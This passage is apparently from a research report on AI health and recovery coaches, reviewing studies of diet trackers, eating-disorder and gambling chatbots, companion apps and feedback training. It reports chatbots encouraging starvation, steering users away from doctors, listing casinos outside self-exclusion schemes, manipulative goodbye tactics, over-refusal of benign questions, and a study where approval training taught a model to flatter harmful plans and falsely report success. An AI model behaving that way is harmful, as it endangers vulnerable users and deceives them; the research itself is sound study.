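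Many of the questionnaires also count deliberately limiting food as a sign of disordered eating, so people who use an app to diet will tend to score higher. Larger surveys don't solve these problems. *Calorie tracking and energy balance* (Slama, Halioua and Claussen, 2026) surveyed 5,902 followers of fitness influencers, but it measured tracking and body image at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

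Following people over several years does show whether app use or disordered eating came first. In a study of 1,446 young Americans that Moody and colleagues include, those who used diet or activity apps as teenagers had more disordered eating as young adults, though a wish to be thin may have come before both. When the researchers questioned 138 of the participants again, symptoms had increased among those who used an app to manage their weight, but not among those who used one to eat healthily or be active. The type of app made no difference, so people's reasons for tracking may matter more than which app they choose.

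### What the randomised trials found

To avoid the problem of causal direction, Samantha Hahn and colleagues randomly assigned some of 200 undergraduate women at the University of Michigan to use MyFitnessPal for a month. The researchers expected the app to raise the risk of an eating disorder, according to a copy of the trial's registration on MedPath. But Moody and colleagues report no difference between the groups in overall disordered eating, fasting, binge eating or compulsive exercise.

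The trial tells us little about women like Leila, however, because Hahn and colleagues excluded them. Moufawad, Hoque and colleagues (2024), in *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, used the same sample and list whom it left out:

- anyone who had ever had an eating disorder diagnosis
- anyone whose questionnaire score indicated a high risk
- anyone who had tracked their diet in the past year
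- anyone with a medical condition that affected what or how much they ate

The exclusions removed the women most likely to be harmed, along with many of those most likely to choose such an app for themselves. There are good ethical reasons for not giving a possibly harmful app to people who are ill, but the study is therefore decent evidence only that a month of tracking doesn't do much harm to women at low risk who track because a researcher asked them to.

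Other trials have also found no increase in disordered eating, but they too have weaknesses. In a year-long weight-loss trial of 250 adults in New Zealand, those who had to use MyFitnessPal for part of the year had no more disordered eating at the end than those who didn't monitor themselves. However, more than a fifth of the participants dropped out, and many of the rest didn't follow the instructions. *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes*, an analysis of another 12-month trial, concludes that recording one's weight encourages healthier eating, without adding to disordered eating, if reminders are few and well timed. But the analysis concerns how consistently people kept recording, so some of the apparent benefit may arise because people who are struggling stop recording.

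*Effectiveness of mHealth interventions targeting physical activity, sedentary behaviour, sleep or nutrition*, a review of digital tools for young people, lists Hahn's trial among those in which an app reduced symptoms. That is hard to reconcile with Moody and colleagues, who report no difference, so it shouldn't reassure anyone. Moody and colleagues conclude that tracking and disordered eating are associated, but that nobody yet knows whether one causes the other.

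Another reason not to apply these results directly to an AI coach is that MyFitnessPal keeps a record and reacts to it in a few set ways, whereas a coach that uses a language model can discuss the record, praise it, and answer a user who asks whether she should eat less tomorrow.

### The risks that experts see in conversation

In *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman asked 15 experts which AI conversations would worry them and sorted the answers into seven kinds of risk. The examples below are invented.

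| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| General health advice | The coach sends standard weight-loss tips to someone with bulimia |
| Encouraging disordered behaviour | It cheers on a user who has decided to skip meals |
| Supporting concealment | It helps a user keep her illness from her family |
| Creating "thinspiration" (material that glorifies extreme thinness) | It writes a story in which being very thin makes a girl happy |
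| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | It agrees that a user has less willpower than her sister |
| Focusing too much on the body | Asked about nerves before a wedding, it talks about how the user will look |
| Narrow views of eating disorders | It assumes that a man who isn't thin can't have one |

An ordinary safety filter would flag nothing in most of these conversations. Winecoff and Klyman point out that the first version of a well-known safety test from the industry group MLCommons explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image from its eating disorder category. A chatbot that gave the same advice as Tessa could therefore have passed the test.

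The experts' clinical knowledge makes the list a credible guide to what to look for, but researchers still need to find out how often chatbots do these things. Winecoff and Klyman recruited the experts through their own contacts and then through referrals. Some of the experts knew little about AI, so the interviewers asked them about similar problems on social media.

### A recovery chatbot in daily use

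In a ten-day field study by Ryuhaerang Choi and colleagues, participants used a chatbot and came to trust it highly. According to Winecoff and Klyman's summary, they also valued having somewhere to describe their experiences and think about their goals without being judged. But the chatbot sometimes supported dieting, encouraged impulsive reactions or drew attention to weight.

The same conversations could therefore comfort someone and make the illness worse. A person who has hidden her eating for years may be so relieved to talk about it that she doesn't question a suggestion to diet. But ten days is too short to learn whether participants' symptoms improved or worsened over the following months.

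### Eleven thousand prompts

Pucci and colleagues tested language models without involving patients. They wrote 11,712 prompts, each combining a statement about the user with a request. Either part could be neutral or risky. A neutral statement might express a wish to eat well, while a risky one might mention an eating disorder or include a misleading claim about who was asking. A neutral request might be for something to eat today, and a risky one for a very restrictive meal plan. They sent the prompts to three small models that anyone can download. The table shows how often each model gave advice, including the few cases in which it gave a warning first.

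| What the user said | What the user asked for | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Neutral | Risky | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Risky | Neutral | 54% | 6% | 54% |
| Risky | Risky | 30% | 17% | 3% |

The models' responses depended much more on who seemed to be asking than on what they asked for. A user who said nothing about an eating disorder could nearly always get a very restrictive plan. This matters because people at risk often don't disclose anything, as Leila's case showed.

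By contrast, Gemma refused 94% of the ordinary requests from users whose statement was risky. In one of these requests, a user with anorexia asked whether she could eat butter. Refusing may avoid bad advice, but it doesn't help her eat the butter. Clinicians told Pucci and colleagues that a reply needs to be empathetic as well as safe.

One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, then rated 268 of the replies. No second rater checked the judgements. Every full refusal counted as safe. When a user asked for something restrictive without mentioning an eating disorder, the clinician rated 71% of the advice from each model unsafe. Even for neutral requests from neutral users, the clinician rated about 30% of the advice from Gemma and Llama unsafe, compared with 4% from Qwen.

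Pucci and colleagues report that 44.7% of the rated replies were safe. This isn't an estimate of how often people get safe answers, because the sample contained about equal numbers from each row of the table, and real users probably don't ask for very restrictive plans half the time. The figure also doesn't match the paper's own breakdown by model, which implies that at least 52% of the 268 replies were safe. The lower figure may cover only the replies that gave advice.

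The refusal counts have a similar problem. Pucci and colleagues detected refusals automatically, using keywords. When the user's statement was risky, they counted full refusals from Qwen for 46% of neutral requests and 70% of risky ones. Yet the clinician's sample of 45 Qwen replies from these two groups contains no full refusals. Either the sample was unusual or the keywords picked up replies that a person wouldn't call refusals. In the second case, Qwen gave advice more often than the table suggests.

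Pucci and colleagues also searched the replies for "food noise", a term for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food, which they extend to language that might provoke them. They found such language in nearly every reply that gave advice, but their word lists include common foods and cooking methods, which are difficult to avoid when suggesting a meal. More tellingly, replies contained more numbers and more restrictive language when the prompt mentioned calories, so a user who already thinks about food in numbers would be given more of them.

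### What small models can't show about current ones

The three models date from 2024 and were small even then, with between seven and nine billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The leading chatbots of late 2026 are far more capable, and their companies add instructions and filters that these models didn't have. Pucci and colleagues say they did not evaluate paid systems.

Newer models may be much better than older ones at detecting that a user who asks permission to eat ordinary food is in trouble. But they could also do more damage by writing a more convincing and personal meal plan for someone who shouldn't have one. Only tests of the current products can show whether they are safer, and those tests would have to last longer than one message. Each of Pucci and colleagues' prompts got a single reply, whereas a coach with a memory might detect warning signs as they build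 up over weeks, or respond to them less as they become routine.

The study of Replika by Juneja and Lomidze (2026) did use longer conversations with a commercial product, but its users were simulated, and Replika is a companion chatbot rather than one of the leading general chatbots. The small models still matter because they are free to download and cheap to run, so a developer could easily build a diet app on one.

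### Characters that promote eating disorders

In all these cases, the chatbots' makers presumably didn't want them to encourage eating disorders, but some of the characters that Futurism found on Character.AI in 2024 existed only to do so. Futurism's reporters posed as a 16-year-old at a healthy weight. One character, described in its profile as a weight-loss coach, had already held more than 13,900 chats. It encouraged the supposed teenager to aim for a dangerously low weight, recommended far too little food and said it wouldn't accept excuses. Another told the teenager that her healthy weight was too high.

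When the reporters mentioned calling a helpline, another character, which played a supportive boyfriend, told them not to and said that only it could help. It also claimed that doctors know nothing about eating disorders. Someone who believed this might become more dependent on the character just when she was thinking of getting treatment.

Character.AI's terms prohibited content that glorifies eating disorders. The company said it would remove characters that broke its rules, and it deleted some of those Futurism had reported but left others online. Each chat also carried a notice telling users to treat everything the character said as fiction. The notice would help someone who had mistaken the boyfriend for a real person, but a girl can know that a character is fictional and still follow the diet it recommends.

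Futurism didn't interview anyone who had become ill after using these characters. Kendrin Sonneville, a nutrition scientist who has worked with Hahn, called the transcripts disturbing but cautioned that researchers hadn't yet studied the effects of such material from chatbots. She said older kinds of pro-anorexia content increase the risk of disordered eating, and that a chatbot can expose users to a lot of such material because the conversation never has to end.

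### Evidence that chatbots can help

The trial of the scripted Tessa is evidence that software can help people at risk, and there is now some evidence for a chatbot that writes its own replies. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a language model they had trained on therapy conversations written for the purpose. The 210 participants had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited. Among those at high risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image fell by an average of 19% in Therabot users, significantly more than in those who waited.

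This result is important because it shows that generated replies need not make people at risk worse. It doesn't show that ordinary AI coaches are safe, because Heinz and colleagues designed Therabot for treatment, and staff monitored the conversations and could step in. The eating-disorder group consisted of people at high risk, so the trial provides little evidence about patients with severe anorexia. As with Tessa, the comparison group was on a waiting list, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the content of the conversations.

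Some researchers still prefer scripted chatbots for people at risk. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes one that now operates in both countries and whose replies clinicians can check in advance.

Self-monitoring is also used to treat eating disorders. Moody and colleagues note that cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the thoughts and habits that keep the illness going, often includes a food diary. A therapist reads the diary with the patient and can ask what happened before a binge. Most apps instead give instant feedback, and some compare users with each other or turn the record into a game. There is also good evidence that monitoring works for people without an eating disorder. *Perceptions of Dietary mHealth Apps Among Adolescents* cites an analysis of 122 diet and exercise programmes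 in which self-monitoring explained more of the difference in results than any other technique. Banning food diaries would deprive both groups of a useful tool.

### Harmful advice, complicity and manipulation

People who complain about these systems often confuse three wrongs. One is harmful advice, which is bad for the person who gets it, whatever anyone intended. The evidence that these systems can give such advice is strong. Tessa did, and so did all three models Pucci and colleagues tested. It is less clear how often current products give harmful advice to people at risk, and how many of those people act on it.

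Complicity is helping someone pursue a harmful goal that one knows about or has good reason to suspect. An example would be writing Hannah a more restrictive plan because she feels guilty after eating. Pucci and colleagues also document this kind of help: each model sometimes gave advice when a user's statement and request were both risky. The weight-loss characters Futurism reported on are an extreme case, because they went along with an underweight goal and praised it.

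A request for a very restrictive plan is a warning sign even if the user discloses nothing else. In the tests, the models missed this sign more often than any other.

There is much less evidence of manipulation than of harm. Nearly all of Pucci and colleagues' simulated users already wanted something, and the models either supplied it or refused. The tracking studies measured symptoms, not whether an app had misdirected anyone's judgement. Some of the risks on Winecoff and Klyman's list, such as exploiting a user's belief that she is worthless, could involve manipulation, but the list doesn't show that any company does this.

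The boyfriend character is the clearest example, although the person talking to it was a reporter. When told of a sensible plan to get help, it made a false claim about doctors and asked the user to trust only it, which would misdirect the judgement of anyone who believed it. Noggle's 1996 account would still require some knowledge of what the character's anonymous creator was trying to do, but Sunstein's definition does not, because the reply plainly discouraged reflection.

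Evidence of manipulation is lacking partly because researchers have mostly checked whether individual replies contain something dangerous. To find manipulation, they would have to examine how a coach influences someone over many conversations and why the company chose its methods. A coach could pass every test of its dietary advice and still make users feel guilty whenever they tried to stop using it.

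## Coaching people with drinking, drug, smoking or gambling problems

People can give up betting completely, but not food. A coach can refuse every request for a betting tip without harming its users, but if it won't discuss butter with someone who has anorexia, she has to face her next meal without its help. People with an addiction are also more likely than people with anorexia to want to stop. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would welcome a coach that helped him resist, while a woman with anorexia may see the same help as an attack on who she is. So a coach can more easily side with someone who has an addiction and get meaningful consent to blunt messages, as Omar's coach did.

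There are exceptions on both sides, such as people who hate their binges and heavy drinkers who like drinking and only want to cut down. Some people have both an eating problem and an addiction, and a rule that works for alcohol ("none at all") may become dangerous if they apply it to a food such as bread.

### Trials from before language models

Most trials of addiction chatbots tested systems that worked from prepared material. One was Woebot, a mental health chatbot that its maker has since withdrawn (*App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*). *A Therapeutic Relational Agent for Reducing Problematic Substance Use (Woebot)* (Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for people who misuse alcohol or drugs. It asked about mood and cravings every day and offered more than 50 lessons and exercises. Some of these drew on motivational interviewing,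 a counselling style that brings out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it.

GAMBOT, a Japanese chatbot for problem gamblers, followed fixed rules inside the messaging app LINE. At about nine every evening it asked users about their gambling, gave them feedback and sent a message based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In Taiwan, Lee, Liaw and colleagues combined a chatbot with an eight-session mindfulness course (*Chatbot-assisted therapy for patients with methamphetamine use disorder*, 2023). The table gives the main results of a randomised trial of each. The Woebot figures come from *A randomized controlled trial of a therapeutic relational agent* (2021), and the methamphetamine figures come from *Digital health interventions for people who use methamphetamine*.

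| Chatbot | People and length | Comparison group | Result with the chatbot, then without | Who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 180 US adults, 8 weeks | Waiting list | 9.1 fewer occasions of use a month; 3.3 fewer | 84% |
| GAMBOT | 197 Japanese adults, 28 days | Questionnaires only | Gambling problem score down 4.4 points out of 27; down 3.2 | 94% |
| Methamphetamine chatbot | 99 patients, 6 months | No chatbot | 19.5% of urine tests positive; 29.6% | 59% |

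Woebot's result looks good given that participants began with about 30 occasions of drinking or drug use a month, but people on the waiting list also improved, by more than a third as much. The groups didn't differ significantly in the trial's other measures of substance use or in mood. Four of the trial's authors worked for the company that made Woebot, according to MobiHealthNews' *Study: Chatbots could help people with substance use disorder avoid relapse*. In the earlier study by Prochaska and colleagues, only 51 of the 101 users completed the final survey. They reported 9.3 fewer occasions a month, but the study had no comparison group to show how much of that drop was due to the chatbot.

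Comparing a treatment with a waiting list also tends to make it look more effective than it is, perhaps because people put off changing until their turn comes. Riper and colleagues (2014) analysed brief programmes for alcohol problems and found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations compared with a waiting list, but only 0.15 compared with people who just answered questionnaires.

The GAMBOT trial used that harder comparison, and the chatbot's advantage of 1.1 points was small enough to be chance (95% confidence interval from 2.8 points better to 0.5 worse). Its users scored lower on a second scale of gambling symptoms, but they didn't bet significantly less money or less often. Yet 74 of the 96 people with the chatbot were still using it at the end of the month, so gamblers can evidently stay engaged with a chatbot without it helping them stop. A second trial, *Guided versus unguided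 chatbot-delivered cognitive behavioral intervention* (2024), compared the chatbot with and without a therapist's guidance. Everyone in it got the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot works.

The methamphetamine trial is the only one of the three whose main result didn't depend on self-reports. It used urine tests, but 41% of the participants dropped out, mostly because they went to prison or the researchers lost contact with them, and the researchers couldn't test people they had lost contact with.

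### A smoking coach that learns how to motivate people

Critics of persuasive software worry most about a coach that learns what works on each person. None of these three trials tested one, but Albers (2025) did in *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation*. Her virtual coach gave daily smokers small tasks to prepare them for quitting, such as finding a picture of the person they wanted to become. Before each task, it asked how they were, including how much energy they had, and then chose a way to motivate them. It learned these choices through reinforcement learning, the method behind the diabetes app Sweetch.

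In the first study, 671 smokers had up to five sessions over about two weeks. Albers divided them among four versions of the coach. The more complex versions took account of the smoker's current state, then of how a message might change that state later, and finally of what had worked on similar people. She found some evidence that the complex versions increased motivation and effort, although the difference in effort took time to appear. Using data from similar people didn't seem to help. Being motivated and trying hard at preparatory tasks also doesn't mean that someone will have quit smoking a year later.

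Under Klenk's definition, such a coach would be manipulative if its designers kept any message that increased effort, regardless of whether it improved the smoker's understanding. But designers also decide which messages the software can choose from. If every message gives smokers a reason to do the task, learning which reason interests a particular smoker is much like what a good teacher does. If some messages provoke groundless guilt, the software will learn which smokers are susceptible to it.

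Albers's second study, with 542 smokers, dealt with disagreements between smokers and experts. For example, smokers don't always believe that exercise can help them quit. She included activities meant to convince smokers that such skills are useful, instead of just having the coach assign them. In simulations, her model led smokers to build 91% of the skills experts recommend within five sessions. The activities meant to persuade smokers had only small effects. A designer who cared only about results might drop them, although they are the part of the programme closest to rational persuasion.

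In a third study, psychology students wrote feedback for some of the 679 smokers and vapers taking part. Albers simulated ways to ration this feedback and found that giving it to those who would benefit most meant favouring people who wanted it and were already doing well. People who were doing badly tended not to want it, so a coach that respects their wishes leaves them with only the software.

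### A gambling coach with therapists watching

Gabi, a gambling coach developed in Australia, uses a language model. Weragoda's *Gabi* reports a 28-day pilot in 2025 with 31 people, 29 of them men. Therapists monitored the conversations each weekday and contacted two participants who seemed distressed, but neither needed further help. Gabi referred two people to a gambling therapy service. One completed treatment and the other declined it. The pilot had no comparison group and didn't try to measure whether Gabi reduced gambling.

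Some participants tested Gabi before confiding in it. They asked how to get the most out of their bets, and one had it choose a number and a colour, then asked which square to bet on. Gabi replied that it was there only to help with gambling harm. That reply is encouraging, but Gabi's developers had trained it on therapists' material and mapped out safe paths for its conversations. Most gamblers who turn to a chatbot will use a general one that no therapist monitors.

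### What general chatbots tell gamblers and drug users

Many people with gambling problems join self-exclusion schemes, such as Gamstop in the UK, which block them from every licensed gambling site in the country. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes a two-week test of seven chatbots in ten European countries. Reporters asked for casinos with the biggest bonuses, sites that don't check age, and sites outside self-exclusion schemes. Three quarters of the replies recommended unlicensed sites. When asked for casinos that aren't on Gamstop, all seven chatbots named some, and Grok described the experience as "potentially more rewarding". Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and had offered lawful alternatives, but in Greece ChatGPT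 had promoted ten casinos, all on the regulator's blacklist.

The reporters deliberately asked for risky things, so three quarters isn't the failure rate for ordinary questions about gambling. But the person most likely to want a casino outside Gamstop is someone who blocked himself and now regrets it. A chatbot that gives him a list helps him undo his own safeguard. The company is complicit if it could have foreseen this, and sales talk about rewards makes it worse by encouraging him to overlook what he is giving up.

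*Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* tested how GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 respond to signs of a gambling problem, using nine prompts based on a standard questionnaire on the subject. Twenty-three experienced treatment professionals compared the replies without knowing which model had written them. They slightly preferred Llama's, but complained that some replies encouraged continued gambling, were too long or were easy to misread. Because the professionals chose between pairs of replies, their votes don't show how often either model gave an unsafe reply.

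Models can also make the opposite mistake and say too little about drugs. In July 2025, Choo, Smith and colleagues asked four models 12 questions about safer injecting and local services (*Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, 2026). They marked the answers against guidance from harm reduction services, which try to make drug use less dangerous for people who haven't stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, ChatGPT-4o 77%, a version of DeepSeek R1 22% and Llama 4 18%. DeepSeek and Llama refused the first question and said little in answer to others. DeepSeek also discouraged the use of equipment that lowers the risk of infection. The scores measure how much of the guidance each model covered, not how safe its advice was, and ChatGPT-4o got a detail about equipment wrong despite its high score.

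But CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave instructions related to substance abuse within minutes of simple interactions. A system can therefore be too permissive with some users and too cautious with others.

Some evidence is more favourable. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, 111 participants rated replies from GPT-4 or Claude to descriptions of people at risk, 35 of them in cases of substance misuse. Overall, 86.5% agreed with the models' suggested actions. But a reader's approval is weaker evidence than a good result for a drug user, and tone may matter more to someone who is ashamed. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* cites research in which models often used labels such as "addict", particularly when the user had used them first.

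These figures don't measure how often current models fail people who disclose an addiction. Companies have since replaced most of these models with more capable ones, and each drug question in Choo and colleagues' test got a single reply with no follow-up.

### Should a coach push for abstinence?

Alcoholics Anonymous and many clinics hold that people with an addiction should aim to stop completely. Others think people should choose their own goal, which may be drinking less or using drugs more safely. Researchers have to take a position on this when they choose what to measure. *A Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Program for Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* counts the percentage of days without drinking, while the Woebot trial counted occasions of use. Someone who still drinks every evening, but half as much, may look unchanged on either measure.

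One argument for abstinence is practical. Keeping to a limit takes judgement, which the first drinks weaken, so not drinking at all is a simpler rule. Advocates also suspect that a goal of moderation may be a way of continuing the addiction, and Sam's "just for tonight" suggests that they are sometimes right.

Some people who refuse to stop will agree to cut down, but they will leave a coach that insists on abstinence. Stopping suddenly can also be dangerous for a dependent drinker, and people who give up opioids lose their tolerance, so a relapse to their old dose can kill them. And adults are entitled to decide that some drinking is worth its risks.

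Supporters of abstinence can accuse their opponents of abandoning people to their addiction, and their opponents can accuse them of pressuring people. Either charge can be fair, depending on what the coach does. Suppose Sam has broken his limit on 14 of the last 20 Fridays. A coach that cheerfully sets the same limit again is abandoning him, even though he chose it. If the coach tells him the figures and asks whether he has thought about stopping altogether, it is recommending abstinence without pressuring him. Withholding help until he agrees to stop would be pressure, and if he refused, it would also be abandonment.

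People who inject drugs can get avoidable infections if an AI model refuses to discuss safer use. The two models that did best in Choo and colleagues' test gave information on safer use. An advocate of abstinence may worry that this amounts to approval, but both models also said that the safest choice is not to inject.

Respecting the user's goal has limits. A coach should tell someone who plans to smoke five cigarettes a day for good that cutting down leaves much of the risk. A gambler who has excluded himself from gambling and now wants a way around the block has two conflicting goals. A coach can decline to help him find a casino without overriding him, because refusing takes away no option he already had. It can still talk to him about why he wants to bet tonight.

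### A recovery coach and a betting operator with the same data

Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* that digital services that feed addictions also produce the data needed to interrupt them. Some recovery apps already ask gamblers about their moods and surroundings during the day. In *A Smartphone-Delivered Ecological Momentary Intervention for Problem Gambling*, Hawker, Merkouris and colleagues (2021) tested one that tries to reduce cravings before they lead to a bet.

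Betting companies know when their customers play and how much they lose. A lawsuit described in Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* alleges that DraftKings, a US betting company, uses AI to find vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then sends them promotions. The gambler who sued still has to prove this. CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans* reports that DraftKings and its rival FanDuel say they offer tools to help addicted gamblers slow down.

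Theo, an invented gambler, wants to stop. On Saturday night he is alone, has just lost three bets in a row, and usually bets again within ten minutes. His recovery coach and his betting company both predict this, and each sends a message:

- The coach: "Rough night? You asked me to check in after losses. Do you want to ring your sister, or block your account until Monday?"
- The betting company: "Rough night? Here's a free bet on us."

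The two senders' techniques are broadly the same. Both use his losses and mood to message him at a weak moment, and both open with sympathy. So timing and personal data alone can't make a message manipulative.

A message isn't manipulative just because its sender is commercial, and a good cause doesn't rule manipulation out. Svenska Spel, Sweden's state-owned betting operator, profits from gambling, but it also uses its data to help people gamble less, phoning customers whose gambling looks risky to offer motivational support. Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible gambling through a motivational telephone intervention to high-risk gamblers*, surveyed 197 people after such calls. If a charity lottery sent Theo the free bet, it would be exploiting his craving just as much, even if it spent the proceeds on a children's hospital.

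Whether coaching is manipulative doesn't depend on its goal either. Lying to Theo that his sister had found out about his losses would be manipulation even if it stopped him betting, just like using a fake health scare to get a smoker to quit.

The two messages use what the sender knows in different ways, though only a close description reveals this difference in technique. The coach's message, which Theo asked for in advance, uses his weak moment to offer him two things he can consider. The free bet is attractive mainly because he is desperate to win his money back, and it works best if he doesn't stop to think. Theo's own goal also matters, because he has rejected the desire that the betting company appeals to. A customer who enjoys betting five pounds on football each week could get the same free bet without anyone exploiting a weakness.

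Whose interest a message serves is still an important warning sign. Theo's coach gains nothing if he places another bet, while every bet he gives up costs the company money. Even a well-meaning operator has to worry that customers it discourages will move to a rival, a risk that Håkansson and colleagues say researchers have rarely studied.

*Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a claim that the company looked for the customers most likely to lose. These customers may not crave gambling, since some people lose steadily because they know little about football. A promotion aimed at them could still be manipulative if it encouraged them to think they were about to win. To find out whether the company was exploiting addiction, a court would need to know what its software predicted about customers and whether anyone removed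 those with signs of a gambling problem from the list.

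## How a coach can come to manipulate without anyone intending it

Somebody at Theo's betting company decided that customers should get a free bet after a run of losses. But a coach can start exploiting people's weaknesses without anyone at the company that makes it deciding that it should. This can happen because the company tunes its app to keep people using it, or trains a language model on the replies that users liked.

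### Apps that earn money from use

Health app companies may charge for downloads, subscriptions or extras inside the app, show advertisements, or sell user data. Sax points out that all of these bring in more money when more people use the app and use it for longer. Companies therefore try to increase engagement, which Apple's guidance to developers calls "the path to monetization".

Companies that make coaching apps measure what users do. Google's tools let a developer record hundreds of kinds of event inside an app and show different versions of it to different groups. A company can run such experiments all the time and keep whatever brings people back. If some users are more likely to open a message when they are lonely, the company may end up sending messages at those times, even if nobody there has thought about loneliness.

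When Sax looked at MyFitnessPal, a blog filled about 80% of the app's home screen. It presented headphones, alarm clocks and skincare as health matters, sometimes in posts that were really advertisements. Sax argues that this health language makes people more preoccupied with their health, and so more receptive to the app, while hiding that their relationship with the app is commercial.

Finally, Sax argues that the conditions for helping users largely overlap with those for exploiting them, as Theo's recovery coach and betting company illustrate. He adds that a company could also use what it knows to decide whom to leave alone.

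On Sax's definition, influence is manipulative if it meets four conditions:

- the influencer intends it
- it serves the influencer's ends, and the influencer either disregards the other person's real interests or looks after them only because that is useful
- it targets something about the person that the influencer knows or guesses to be exploitable
- the influencer doesn't announce it

The fourth condition is weaker than the secrecy that Susser and colleagues require. Sax imagines someone who used to work in a meditation app's data department and knows exactly how its messages work, but whom they may still influence. The second condition excludes influence meant only for the person's own good, so a father who guilt-trips his daughter only to keep her safe isn't manipulating her in Sax's sense. That will strike many people as odd, but Sax wants to reserve the word for the wrong of using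 people.

One objection is that profit and benefit often coincide. People who get fitter may keep paying, and a coach that nobody opens can't help anyone. Sax replies that better health is then only a by-product. A company that pushes everyone to use its app more will also push people with a history of eating disorders, some of whom would be better off deleting it.

His reply works for those users but is less convincing for everyone else. A company can seek profit and still benefit its customers, as a baker does. Sax accepts that the profit motive alone doesn't make a company manipulative, since all four conditions have to hold. A better test is what the company does when the profitable choice no longer benefits the user, such as whether it stops sending reminders to a man who has reached his goal or to a woman who has started recording every mouthful.

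Sax had little direct evidence of how companies run their apps. They keep their methods secret, so he read their job advertisements. In 2018 the meditation app Headspace advertised for an analyst to find the "key levers" for growth, retention and revenue. Sax acknowledges that such advertisements suggest how an app is run but don't prove it. He identifies a risk, but doesn't show how many health apps manipulate people.

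### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

What a product does when someone tries to leave is easier to observe than what its makers intended. In 2025, people deleting a Character.AI account saw a message warning that they would lose "the love that we shared" (quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Somebody at the company presumably wrote or approved that message. It is much harder to tell whether anyone wrote or approved the replies that a chatbot generates.

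*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, did so.

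The most common tactic, used in about a third of these replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say the same thing without manipulating anyone, so the 37.4% probably includes some harmless remarks. Other replies were much worse, such as role-play in which the companion physically stopped the user from leaving.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got a randomly assigned reply, and everyone was free to leave.

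| What the companion did | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the person well | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Said that it needed them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Said that they were leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complained that they hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbed them by the arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

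People stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to go. The delays were short, and the experiment didn't involve health coaching or select people with an addiction or eating disorder.

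In a later experiment, 1,137 people read the same replies. The needy, complaining and grabbing ones made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint didn't, although people rated it more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that kept whatever increased use without causing complaints would therefore tend to keep the hint, the most effective tactic of the five.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the real apps' replies came from training, developers' instructions or something else. They also don't know whether the designers were aware of the replies.

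### Training a model on approval

After learning from large amounts of text, language models usually go through further training on feedback. Some of this can come from users who click thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated what a model learns if its training rewards users' approval. Their procedure had five steps:

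1. A language model wrote thousands of opening situations, each with a user who had a problem or a request.
2. Llama 3, a small model that already had safety training, replied to them.
3. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
4. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained Llama to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.
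5. They repeated the process with the retrained model until the ratings stopped rising.

They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user is tempted to drink, gamble or overeat, for example | Encouragement | To encourage the habit |
| Advice: a user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The conversation, if they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
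| Booking: the software for buying a ticket fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to put the user off the trip |
| Politics: a user gives an opinion | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Nearly all the replies were harmless at first, except for some in the advice setting, but harmful ones appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of stealing medicine to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and said it was proud of her.

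Not everyone who talks to a therapist wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Users whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded such encouragement, while those described as independent rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. This earned the highest ratings because it gave both groups what they liked.

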